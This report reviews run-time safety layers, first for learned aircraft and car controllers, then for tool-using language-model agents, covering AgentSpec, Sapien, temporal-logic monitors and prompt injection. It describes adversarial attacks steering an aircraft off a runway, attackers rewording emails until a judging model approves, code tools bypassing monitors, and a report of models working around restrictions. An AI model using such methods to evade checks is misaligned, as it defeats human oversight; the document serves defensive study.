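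The box grows where the network is more vulnerable to attack, so the filter is more conservative there. In a taxiing simulation, an attack with ε = 0.021 steered the unprotected aircraft off the runway. With GUARDIAN, the aircraft stayed on the runway, as did all 100,000 simulated paths consistent with the readings. Each step took about 0.032 seconds, well within the 0.1 seconds between commands.

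For a few metres of the run, the box extended beyond the edge of the runway, and the filter ordered the sharpest possible right turn. This doesn't invalidate the proof, because the filter had kept the aircraft in a recoverable state until then, and right was the safe direction to turn from every position in the box that was near the edge. The theorem requires such a common direction whenever the filter intervenes. If the box were so large that the aircraft might be near either edge, a right turn could save it or take it off the runway. Rober and colleagues can check part of this requirement in advance, but the filter has to check the size of the box during the run.

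GUARDIAN was also compared with three earlier filters on a system with one state variable. Two of these stayed safe but kept further from the limit than necessary, and the third crossed it. When the noise doubled, one of the two cautious filters could no longer find a command that met its own safety condition. GUARDIAN remained safe at both noise levels.

The taxiing images had only 8 × 16 pixels, and the proof covers machines with a single control input. The computation needed to find safe states in advance also grows exponentially with the number of state variables. Verification tools may become fast enough for larger images, but the error limit on unaltered images would still be difficult to establish. Rober and colleagues assume engineers can do this by calibration after training. For the network that had seen only morning images, a limit measured in the morning could have stopped holding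 by 4 p.m., even without an attacker.

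## Whether a run-time layer can stand in for assurance of the component

GUARDIAN protects an aircraft from errors in its neural network, but its proof depends on a limit on those errors, which engineers can get only by testing the network. A run-time layer may therefore require some evidence about the component it monitors. People who consider such layers useful disagree about how much evidence is required and what kind.

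According to Hobbs and colleagues, a significant benefit of run-time assurance is that engineers no longer need to design the main controller to traditional safety standards. Brat and Pai take the opposite view, that using a run-time layer does not remove the obligation to assure the system underneath.

### The reasons on each side

Hobbs and colleagues argue that the traditional standards may not fit an advanced controller. The run-time layer is also easier to verify, because its proof covers only safety, not performance. Like the Simplex proof, this proof still holds when engineers change the controller. The layer also lets engineers test new controllers on real machines without putting the machines at risk.

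But Hobbs and colleagues add that run-time assurance should increase confidence in safety but is no substitute for some confidence in the main controller. They object to the standards, so confidence in the controller could still come from other kinds of evidence.

Brat and Pai consider the whole machine, whose designers have to show that the component, the run-time layer and everything else are safe together. A poorly understood component may interact with the rest in ways nobody foresaw, and assurance of the component provides a second line of defence against such interactions.

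In the braking example, suppose the learned controller sometimes brakes hard for shadows on a busy motorway. The switching rule never triggers, because braking doesn't close the gap to an obstacle ahead, but a lorry may hit the car from behind. The engineers could add a second rule for this hazard if they think of it. For any hazard outside the layer's safety property, they can rely only on their evidence about the controller itself.

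### What ASTM and NASA's researchers ask of the layer

ASTM's standard for run-time assurance in aircraft, F3269-21, is closer to the position of Hobbs and colleagues. According to Brat and Pai, it advocates the architecture for functions that have not gone through traditional development assurance. It also warns designers not to use the layer "as a substitute for poor complex function design and/or implementation". Brat and Pai use this warning to argue that the objectives of ordinary assurance distinguish a poor design from a good one, so a designer who skips them can't know whether the warning applies.

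The two documents agree much more closely about the run-time layer. Brat and Pai's recommendations, written at NASA to inform regulators, match many of ASTM's requirements part by part.

| Part | Brat and Pai | Related ASTM requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | The monitor confirms that its inputs are valid and trusted | An input manager supplies the monitor with assured data |
| Monitor | It works in all foreseeable conditions, and whatever makes the component fail does not disable it | The system covers all the conditions it is meant to cover |
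| Switch | Switching back and forth does not make the machine unstable | Exactly one function controls the output at any time, and the design deals with delays and sudden changes |
| Fallback | It is correct and safe from any viable state in which the monitor may call on it | Its output is available at the moment of selection |

Brat and Pai also want the monitor to detect an impending violation early enough for the fallback to preserve safety. Engineers must trace the monitor's code back to its requirements, and the requirements back to the safety analysis. The layer's level of assurance must match the worst outcome it is supposed to prevent, and must never be lower than the component's. For a critical function, the cost of assuring the layer may therefore offset some of the savings that Hobbs and colleagues hope for on the controller.

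### Severity and the fallback

Much of the disagreement disappears once the consequences of failure and the reliability of the fallback are fixed. Let λ be the number of dangerous errors that the component makes per hour, and q the probability that the layer fails to prevent harm when one occurs. If the component's errors and the layer's failures are independent,

accident rate = λ × q.

If the assumptions of the Simplex proof hold, q is zero. In practice, q is the chance that one of them fails, for example because the fallback starts late or the brakes are weak.

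Commercial aviation requires the most serious failures to have a probability below 10⁻⁹, which Hobbs and colleagues explain as one in a billion flight hours. The table gives the highest rate of dangerous errors the component may have under this limit and under a limit of 10⁻⁵ per hour, chosen here to represent a much milder failure.

| Chance that the layer fails when needed | Severe failure, limit 10⁻⁹ | Milder failure, limit 10⁻⁵ |
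|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | One error in 100 million hours | One in 10,000 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | One in a million hours | One in 100 hours |
| 1 in 100,000 | One in 10,000 hours | One an hour |

If the layer fails once in a thousand times, engineers guarding against the milder failure need about 300 hours without a dangerous error from the component, at 95% confidence. Any competent test programme could provide that, so Hobbs and colleagues are right in practice. For the severe failure, the same layer leaves engineers needing three million hours, so they would have to find other evidence about how the component works, which is what Brat and Pai ask for. To make the component's quality irrelevant, even if it makes a dangerous error every hour, the layer would have to fail less than once in a billion times.

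Some machines also have no good fallback. A taxiing aircraft can stop, but one in flight that is short of fuel and can find the runway only with a learned vision system may have nothing to switch to. Then q is close to 1, and the component has to meet the limit almost alone.

The remaining dispute is about the form of the evidence. Brat and Pai want the ordinary assurance processes to continue to apply, though they accept that machine learning raises assurance problems that remain unsolved even with a run-time layer. Applied strictly, their principle keeps learned components out of the most critical functions until someone solves those problems. The calculation requires only an upper limit on the component's dangerous errors and good reason to believe that those errors don't share causes with the layer's failures. A conventional development process can support both claims, but other methods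 might too.

### The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System

The system that saved the unconscious F-16 pilot is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS). It went into service on the jets in autumn 2014, less than two years before that rescue. Brat and Pai describe it as an award-winning example of run-time assurance for safety.

The Auto GCAS rescue showed that automatic intervention can succeed where warnings fail. It is much weaker evidence on whether a run-time layer can replace assurance of the component, because Auto GCAS overrides a human pilot rather than a learned model.

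Pilots are themselves extensively assured. Goodloe points out that safety-critical systems require certified equipment and licensed human operators. Candidates for a licence must demonstrate well-documented skills and procedures. They often must also reach a minimum age and spend time under a mentor, sometimes years, and those who can't cope with critical and seemingly chaotic situations drop out. Auto GCAS is therefore a layer on top of an assured component, the pilot, as Brat and Pai recommend.

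Some researchers have proposed licensing learned components in the same way. Goodloe considers the idea reasonable but far from ready. A skills test might carry over to a machine, but nobody understands what a person's maturity or a mentor's judgement contributes to safety well enough to devise an equivalent.

A learned controller's failures may also be harder for a run-time layer to handle than a pilot's. The turn made the F-16 pilot unconscious but did not affect the computer. A learned controller and its monitor may depend on the same camera, so one fault could affect both. A conscious pilot also seldom flies towards the ground by mistake, whereas a learned controller with a gap in its training data could make the same dangerous error every time it meets certain conditions.

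Auto GCAS covers a single hazard, a collision with the ground. Even for that hazard, investigators can't estimate q from a list of rescues alone, because they also need the number of crashes that the system should have prevented and did not. One success is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a system that fails up to 95% of the time. A successful rescue is also more likely to become well known than a needless pull-up.

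### The cost of needless interventions

Fighter pilots often fly close to the ground on purpose. If Auto GCAS pulled up whenever they did, it would spoil their missions and they would want to switch it off, and a layer that is switched off has a q of 1.

Needless interventions can also cause accidents. If f is the number of them per hour and h is the chance that one does harm, the calculation becomes

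accident rate = λq + fh.

Suppose the component makes one dangerous error in a million hours and the layer misses one such error in a thousand. The first term is then 10⁻⁹ per hour, which equals the limit for severe failures. If the layer also intervenes needlessly once in 100 hours, and one such intervention in a million causes a severe accident, the second term is 10⁻⁸ per hour. The layer has reduced the risk about ninetyfold, from 10⁻⁶ to 1.1 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, but the total is still eleven times the limit, almost entirely because of needless interventions.

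The best setting for the layer also depends on the component. Suppose the alternative to this sensitive layer is a more tolerant one that misses one dangerous error in a hundred but intervenes needlessly only once in 10,000 hours, and that each needless intervention does the same harm as before.

| Dangerous errors by the component | Accidents per billion hours, sensitive layer | Accidents per billion hours, tolerant layer |
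|---|---|---|
| One in 100,000 hours | 20 | 100 |
| One in 10 million hours | 10 | 1.1 |

The sensitive layer is better for the poor component, but the tolerant one is far better for the good component. Engineers therefore need to know something about the component to choose between them. This weakens the claim that changes to the controller don't affect the safety case. The Simplex proof still holds after such a change, but the balance between accidents prevented and accidents caused may shift.

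Brat and Pai allow for this in their recommendations. They advise designers to identify the hazards that the monitor itself introduces, and to weigh the consequences of a failed response against the benefit of a successful one. They also distinguish legitimate violations from false ones, which they say should trigger a self-test. EASA, too, wants applicants to include the protective layer in the system's safety assessment.

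### Training with the layer in place

The component may also adapt to the layer. Hobbs and colleagues note that researchers sometimes run the layer while a system learns by trial and error. This lets the component train on a real machine without wrecking the machine. But the component's training then never includes the crashes its commands would have caused.

Suppose the car's controller is trained with the switching rule active and rewarded only for arriving quickly. It gets the same reward whether it brakes for an obstacle itself or the fallback does, so training gives it no incentive to brake. It may drive at full speed towards every obstacle, yet its safety record will look perfect because the fallback prevents the collisions.

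The controller's own reliability matters when the layer fails. If the car meets ten obstacles an hour and the layer fails once in a thousand times, this controller, which leaves all braking to the layer, crashes once in 100 hours. With the same layer, a controller that brakes by itself on all but one approach in a thousand crashes once in 100,000 hours, if the two kinds of failure are independent.

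Engineers can discourage a controller from depending on the layer by reducing its reward whenever the layer intervenes. To check whether this worked, they should train one group of controllers with the layer and another without it, then test both in simulation with the layer on and off. If the first group does well only when the layer is on, it depends on the layer. Counting interventions while the layer is on can also reveal dependence, without any crashes. Measuring only the protected system's safety would not reveal it.

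### Regulators and standards bodies in 2026

EASA has the clearest published position on what a run-time layer may replace. Issue 2 of its concept paper (March 2024) accepts that applicants can't always open the "AI black box" far enough to meet every objective. If they can't fully explain a learned component or assure its training, a layer of what EASA calls safety risk mitigation may cover the residual risk.

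EASA suggests two ways for an applicant to gain confidence in this mitigation. The system can monitor the component's output, deactivate the AI-based system when necessary and recover through a traditional backup. Or, where relevant, the user can switch the function off to avoid being distracted by wrong outputs. In both cases the output is no longer used, so the credit is for detection followed by intervention, whether by the system or a human. EASA also wants organisations to collect in-service data for a continuous safety assessment. This monitoring alone can reveal a growing problem, but it doesn't fill a gap in the original evidence.

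Mitigation cannot make up for an incomplete safety assessment or missing work on information security. It also does not lift EASA's initial bar on learned components at levels A and B, and EASA rules out reducing the assurance level of items inside the AI part of a system. On the whole, EASA's position is closer to Brat and Pai's than to that of Hobbs and colleagues. The layer can cover what remains after the applicant has done the work on the component.

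This may change. EASA proposed a third issue on 3 June 2026 and took comments until 12 August. mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blogger's summary of the proposal's opening chapters, describes a new reduction of one assurance level for AI that is shown to make operations safer overall, though never for the most catastrophic failures. It says the proposal would also let an independent oversight system replace a human supervisor in some highly automated operations. Installing a monitor would not be enough to qualify for the reduction, because the applicant would have to prove the safety benefit.

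In a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) also applies to AI tools a principle that Hobbs and colleagues could welcome. A tool may need no qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output, but it does need qualification, at a level that fits the risk, if a safety-related activity relies on the output without such a check. In Sha's sorting example, too, a complete check of the result makes the origin of the list irrelevant. People using a tool on the ground can usually wait for the check and discard a wrong result, but neither is possible once a steering command has taken effect in flight.

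Binding rules will take some time yet. In November 2025, EASA published a formal proposal with detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, in response to the EU's AI Act. Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open* describes it as a generic framework, which a second proposal, planned for 2026, was to incorporate into the rules for particular areas of aviation.

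The industry standard is also late. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), SAE International and EUROCAE's presentation of the seventh draft to American regulators, gave June 2026 as the publication target. A first ballot had produced about 1,800 comments. The target is now the end of 2026, and EUROCAE plans a follow-up study in June 2027 of what reinforcement learning would require.

The draft concentrates on how engineers build the component. It covers models that learn from labelled examples before use and do not change afterwards. Once deployed, such a model counts as software and is qualified only if it is correct, so a doubtful model with a good monitor has no intermediate status. Engineers must still assess the hazards of the whole function to check that it stays within the draft's limit of level C. The draft does not change the existing standards for complete systems, so a designer who wants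 credit for a fallback would have to seek it under those standards.

Like Hobbs and colleagues, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) states on its *Technical Discipline* page on machine learning that assurance of such systems cannot rely on traditional design assurance. The agency has funded research on the alternatives. For NASA and the FAA, Peterson, DeVore and colleagues (2020) compared ordinary practice with a run-time layer in *Run Time Assurance as an Alternate Concept to Contemporary Development Assurance Processes*. They studied the control system of an electric vertical-takeoff aircraft, with a layer that switches from highly automated software to simpler software before a safety requirement is violated.

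More recent work for the FAA focuses again on assuring the component itself. Paul, Prince and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*, consider a hypothetical aircraft that uses three cameras and neural networks to line up with the middle of the runway after touchdown. They assume the most demanding design assurance level, A. Their method is based on three "overarching properties", which the FAA and NASA are considering as an alternative to the existing standards. Roughly, the developers have to show that the specified behaviour is the desired one, that the product behaves as specified, and that anything else it does is harmless.

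Paul and colleagues require the surrounding system to handle networks that behave unpredictably. They also want an argument that connects the network's accuracy, robustness and training data to the hazards of the whole aircraft. Such an argument is evidence about the component, though not in the form DO-178C demands. It suggests a middle course between the two positions, but the report is not FAA policy and the system exists only as a research case.

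Hobbs and colleagues disagree with the FAA about updates. According to the FAA's AI roadmap, as quoted by Unmanned Airspace, the need to assure each new version limits how often developers can release one. Hobbs and colleagues see avoiding repeated verification as a main advantage of the run-time layer. However, the roadmap also calls for assurance methods proportionate to the revision, so a small change to a well-protected component might need little new evidence.

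### Data that could settle the disagreement

If Hobbs and colleagues are right, two very different controllers behind the same good layer should have similar safety records in service. If Brat and Pai are right, the less assured controller should cause more harm, either in ways the layer was not built to prevent or in conditions where the layer is weak.

An operator could test this by flying two learned controllers on the same type of aircraft, on the same routes and with the same layer. Developers would follow the draft standard's full process for one controller and run only performance tests on the other. The operator would record every intervention and whether it was needed, every failure to intervene, and every incident that the layer's safety property didn't cover, along with the state of the sensors at the time. Brat and Pai already recommend keeping the monitor's data for later analysis.

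Such records would accumulate slowly where they matter most, because the better the component is, the less often ordinary use tests the layer. By the 3/n rule, showing that the layer fails on fewer than one in a thousand dangerous errors requires about 3,000 such errors, all handled successfully. If the component makes one dangerous error in a million flight hours, that takes three billion flight hours.

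Engineers can provoke errors, as Collins Aerospace did with its badly trained networks, but they have to show that the provoked errors resemble natural ones. Machines that often need help but do little damage when they fail would provide natural errors much sooner. A fleet of 100 warehouse robots, each needing one intervention an hour, would need 3,000 interventions in 30 hours.

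## Whether either approach carries over to language-model agents

A language-model agent acts through tools, which are functions that read an inbox, run a program or pay a bill. The model proposes a call, and ordinary software called the harness runs it and returns the result to the model, which then proposes the next call. No equation describes how an email affects its recipient, so the stopping distances and recoverable sets used to protect a car have no direct counterpart for these agents.

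An agent is easier to control than a car in one respect. A car keeps moving during a check, whereas the harness can hold an agent's call, such as one to send an email, until the check finishes. The designer therefore needs no margin for what happens in the meantime, but still has the hard part of deciding which calls are harmful.

### Tool calls as a trace

An agent's trace is the list of its tool calls, with their arguments and results. Schneider's automaton for downloaded code expresses, almost unchanged, the rule that an agent must not send a message after reading a private file. If the agent reads a file of salaries and then proposes an email, the automaton rejects the email. A monitor between the model and the tools can therefore block the email, while one that reads a log of completed calls detects the violation just as correctly, but only after the email has been sent.

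When the harness checks each call before running it, the guarantee is easy to prove. The empty trace obeys the rule, and the harness runs a call only if the trace still obeys the rule with that call added, so every trace obeys the rule whatever the model proposes. This proof doesn't use the model's probabilities. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, states that safety is a matter of probability for agents with random behaviour, which is true of an unguarded agent. Repeated tries don't weaken the guarantee, because a fixed rule gives the same answer each time.

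An agent's session also ends, so a monitor can reach verdicts that it could not reach on an infinite trace. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) uses a version of temporal logic for finite traces. For "every request eventually gets an answer", its monitor treats an unanswered request as an open obligation during the session and as a violation once the session ends. On an infinite trace, no monitor could ever reach a verdict on this requirement. However, a verdict at the end of the session comes too late for enforcement. For safety properties, Xiao and colleagues prove that the same automaton gives matching results whether it blocks calls during a session or checks a recording afterwards, provided that the rule's assumptions about the environment hold. This supports the view that checking and enforcing are one activity for rules that the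 harness can enforce by blocking.

The proof also assumes that every action passes through the check (the no-bypass assumption). This assumption is hard to satisfy when a tool runs arbitrary Python code, because the monitor approves one call and the program inside it may then send ten messages. Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) that its models sometimes worked around a restriction instead of stopping. A rule that forbids one route is therefore weaker than a rule that lists the permitted routes and blocks all others.

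### AgentSpec

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) is one of the first general systems for enforcing rules on agents. Each rule has a trigger, a check and a response. For example, before any bank transfer, the system checks whether the recipient is a family member and, if not, asks the user to confirm. A rule can also stop the agent, run a predefined action, or ask the language model to reconsider. Asking the model to reconsider gives no guarantee, because it relies on the untrusted component.

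Checking a rule's conditions took less than 3 milliseconds on average, while the agents ran for 10 to 25 seconds. In tests with household robot tasks, the agent carried out none of the dangerous instructions when the rules were active. Without the rules, it carried out 79% of the dangerous instructions in the worst of ten categories. Its success rate on safe tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3% with the rules active.

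The results for agents that write and run code are less clear. Wang and colleagues report that AgentSpec prevented over 90% of unsafe executions, but its rules flagged only 333 of the 422 programs that the agent tried to run, or 79%. The share exceeds 90% only when two categories are excluded because inspection showed that the agent had not written the flaw it was asked for. Human reviewers then let 58 of the 333 flagged programs run because they were harmless. Wang and colleagues wrote the rules for the same 25 kinds of risk that they tested, so the test shows that AgentSpec can express useful rules, but not how well those rules would handle unanticipated risks.

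### Sapien

Whether a payment is legitimate can depend on what the user asked for, which a fixed rule cannot account for. *Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a system from Google, therefore generates a new policy for each task. If the user writes "Pay my Acme invoice", the policy lets the agent read the list of invoices and then pay Acme the amount on the list. It blocks any payment that is made before the agent has read the list, goes to anyone else, or is for any other amount.

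A separate language model writes the policy from the user's request and the tools' documentation, before the agent reads anything an attacker could have written. This protects the policy against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page the agent reads. Sapien then compiles the policy into an automaton that also stores the results of earlier calls. If the user delegates part of the task, as in "do the tasks on my to-do list", the policy contains a gap that the same model fills once the agent has fetched the list.

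To measure security, Tiffany and colleagues assumed that an attacker already controlled the agent completely, and asked whether the policy allowed any sequence of calls that achieved the attacker's goal. The result therefore does not depend on how well the agent resists attacks. This test resembles the requirement on certified sets of actions, where a single harmful member counts as a failure. The baseline is a simple list of permitted tools for each task. They ran AgentDojo, a set of 97 short tasks, with four models. Toolathlon has 108 longer tasks, and its column gives the results for one model, Gemini 3.8 Flash.

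| | AgentDojo | Toolathlon |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks ruled out by Sapien | 93–95% | 65% |
| Attacks ruled out by a list of tools | 83–87% | 32% |
| Tasks completed with Sapien, compared with no policy | 1 to 5 fewer out of 97 | Success rate within 4% |
| Average time per task with Sapien | 66–144 s | 679 s |
| Average time per task with no policy | 12–62 s | 548 s |

Checking a call against the fixed parts of the policy takes less than a millisecond. Nearly all the extra time goes into writing the policy, and writing one for a Toolathlon task took 148 seconds on average. The figure for attacks is lower on Toolathlon because the cases are harder, with the attacker's goals using the same tools as the user's task.

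### Monitoring recorded runs

In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues tested run-time verification without enforcement by replaying recorded agent runs through MonPoly, an existing monitor for temporal logic with data and time limits. Each of their five general rules requires approval before a risky action, such as a deletion or a payment.

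On AgentDojo runs with GPT-4o, the rules flagged 70.1% of the successful attacks but also 29.3% of the harmless runs. If one run in a thousand contained a successful attack, only about one alarm in 420 would be real. In 52.4% of the successful attacks, the first alarm came before the final harmful call. In another 17.7%, it came at that call, which is early enough for an enforcer that checks tool calls before they run but too late for a monitor that reads the log afterwards.

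The problem was in the traces, not the monitor. On STAC, a second collection of attacks, MonPoly flagged 347 of 483 recordings. Three other monitors flagged the same number, including one whose algorithm has a computer-checked proof of correctness. In AgentDojo, the user sends one message at the start and never gets a chance to approve anything, so the rule "no payment without approval" forbids every payment. In the banking tasks, the rules flagged 97.4% of the successful attacks and 79.2% of the harmless runs.

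More informative traces allow better rules. Kekatos and colleagues replaced the general payment rule with one that raises an alarm only if the recipient had never appeared in the account data. False alarms in the banking tasks fell from 44% to 24% of harmless runs, but detection also fell, from 79% to 70%. An attacker may also be able to plant text that makes an unknown recipient look familiar, much as a false sensor reading can mislead a car's monitor. In the tests, the monitor avoided this by accepting only answers to lookups that the agent itself had made. This defence fails if the attacker controls the tool that answers the lookups.

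### Requirements that resist formal statement

Companies write most of their policies in ordinary language, and translating them into formal rules can lose part of the meaning. In *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025) enforce customer service rules such as "identify the customer before opening an order". A solver checks each tool call while the model is still generating it, and the model tries again if the call would break a rule. With GPT-5, compliance rose from 83.7% to 100%, and the share of tasks the agent completed within policy rose from 66.1% to 70.6%.

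An enforcer should score 100% on the rules it enforces, but those rules may not match the policy. For example, one policy allows refunds only to the original payment method or to an existing gift card in the customer's account, but the printed formula accepts any payment method whose name contains "gift_card". A refund to a stranger's gift card would pass unless another rule or the refund tool checks who owns the card.

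Language models make similar errors when they write rules. For AgentSpec, OpenAI's o1 turned a guideline about pouring liquids safely into a ban on all pouring, including watering a houseplant. Its rules for household hazards had a reported recall of 71%, meaning they missed about three hazards in ten. The same study also reports that they caught 96% of hazardous cases, and the two figures can't both be right. In Sapien, one policy blocked a legitimate booking because it required the hotel to be "London Luxury Hotel", which the database listed as "London Luxury".

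With *AgentLTL* (2026), engineers write constraints directly in terms of the tools and their argument types, which avoids the translation. This removes one source of error, but someone still has to decide what the constraints should be, which is hardest for general-purpose agents. In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) observe that correctness is not easy to specify or check for research, correspondence or programming. A rule about payments can still be exact even if nobody can define a good research report, so formal rules are better suited to limiting what such an agent does than to judging the quality of its work.

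### Events whose meaning another model must judge

Even the rule about private files depends on an event that software may not be able to recognise. A program can check whether a file is in a folder called "private", but it can't easily detect a secret in a file of meeting notes. Engineers can label every file in advance, treat every unlabelled file as private, or use another language model to classify the files.

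Sapien uses another model for such questions, for instance to check that an email to Alice faithfully summarizes a document. The model receives only the document and the email, and its answer can block the call but can't permit anything that the fixed rules forbid. If an attacker gets the model to approve a false summary, Alice may receive it, but the email still goes only to Alice.

Of the attacks that Sapien's policies failed to rule out, 82% on AgentDojo and 84% on Toolathlon depended on meaning, usually because the harm was in the content of a file or message that the agent was allowed to write. These figures assume that every judging model is deceived every time, so in practice these models would stop some of the attacks. They could not stop harm in the agent's final reply to the user, because the reply isn't a tool call and so isn't checked.

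A judging model also brings back the problem of repeated tries. When Sapien blocks a call, it returns the failed condition and its code to the agent. This lets an agent correct an honest mistake, but an agent under an attacker's control can use the same message to reword its email until the judging model accepts it. Engineers could limit the number of tries or stop the task after several failures, though either measure would also hinder honest agents to some degree.

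Rules that check only a run's structure miss much of what makes it harmful. Kekatos and colleagues also replayed the 571 agent records in R-Judge, where many of the dangers are privacy leaks or bad advice. Their rules flagged 24% of the unsafe records and 16% of the safe ones.

### Irreversible actions and the missing fallback

For an agent, the closest equivalent of a recoverable state is one in which a trusted procedure can undo everything the agent has done. Moving a file to a recycling folder keeps the system in such a state, but permanently deleting it does not. A list of undo procedures could therefore replace the physical model for some tools. Researchers can't yet test this idea on the recordings that Kekatos and colleagues examined, because those recordings don't include information on whether actions are reversible.

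For a large payment or a public message, the last chance to intervene is before the call. Tiffany and colleagues suggest asking a human to confirm such actions in a separate step after the policy check, because the right threshold depends on how much risk the user accepts. This step relies on the human judging each request carefully, which is unlikely if most requests are harmless.

Blocking a call can do harm. Suppose an agent has to change a customer's flight. It cancels the old booking, and then the policy blocks the new one because the fare has risen above the limit. Every call that the harness ran obeyed the rules, but the customer has no flight. A better policy would require the agent to secure the new booking before it cancels the old one. Stopping at any point would then leave the customer with at least one flight. If stopping is harmless after every permitted call, it can serve as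 the fallback, and the Simplex argument carries over. Some tasks can't be ordered so that stopping is always harmless, for example when the airline won't issue a second ticket to a passenger who still holds the first.

When a call is blocked, Sapien usually lets the agent try something else. This worked well on Toolathlon, where the agent resolved 84% of blocked calls within one retry. On AgentDojo, the four models had 54 blocked calls in total, and only 17 were followed by a permitted one. Most of the blocked calls were the action the task required, such as changing a payment, so the agent had no alternative. Of the 20 tasks with a blocked call, 11 failed.

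A safety rule doesn't count such failures, because an agent that refuses every task never breaks it. Gopinath (2026), in *AI Alignment as a Systems Problem*, therefore specifies two sets of behaviours. L_min contains those that the system must be able to produce, and L_max those that it may produce. The requirement is

L_min ⊆ L_system ⊆ L_max.

The right-hand part is the usual safety requirement. The left-hand part rules out universal refusal if L_min contains some completed tasks. It doesn't guarantee that the agent will complete any particular task, only that the system can. An attacker who persuades an agent to give up would violate neither part, and Tiffany and colleagues accept that Sapien does not protect against this.

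### Simplex, proof checking and layered defences

The Simplex design of Zheng and colleagues for machines with large models relies on an explicit interface. The large model turns camera images into a list of objects, positions and uncertainties, outputs "unknown" when the evidence is too weak, and doesn't steer directly. An explicit interface also suits agents well, since ordinary software can check a payment call that names the recipient and amount. The verified safe controller is harder to transfer. A narrow service may have a substitute, as when the agent of Kamath and colleagues refused an improper refund and passed the case to a human. But no single procedure could take over all the work of an agent that handles any office task.

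Gopinath proposes that software check a proof before each important step. Each component of a system may advance only if the component above it has confirmed that the step meets their shared conditions. The main theorem, which Gopinath formalised in the proof-checking language Lean, states that if every component and every connection meets its local obligations, the whole system meets its specification. Checking a proof is much easier than finding one, so an untrusted model could write the proofs, just as an untrusted program could sort the list in Sha's example. But the running system of communicating proof checkers is still a proposal. Someone would also have to prove that a step in the formal model corresponds to what the real software does, such as sending one particular payment. A proof covers only the properties in the specification, so it can't show whether an email is misleading.

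Traditional assurance of a critical component requires engineers to understand its behaviour almost completely. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) consider this infeasible for AI, so they recommend guarding the AI with a hierarchy of simpler systems, some of them conventional software with strong assurance. In their 2025 paper, they add that checks on systems built around a language model will probably need more AI. They want these checkers to be different from the systems they monitor and demonstrably more reliable.

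Sapien's results suggest adding a judging model to the fixed rules, since most of the remaining attacks depend on meaning. A judging model could catch some of these attacks, while a second set of fixed rules would add little. A text that deceives the agent may also deceive the judging model, but the fixed rules would still limit the damage. If the policy allows one payment of at most $100 to a known supplier, an attacker who deceives both models can misdirect at most $100, as long as the record of known suppliers is correct and every payment goes through the check.
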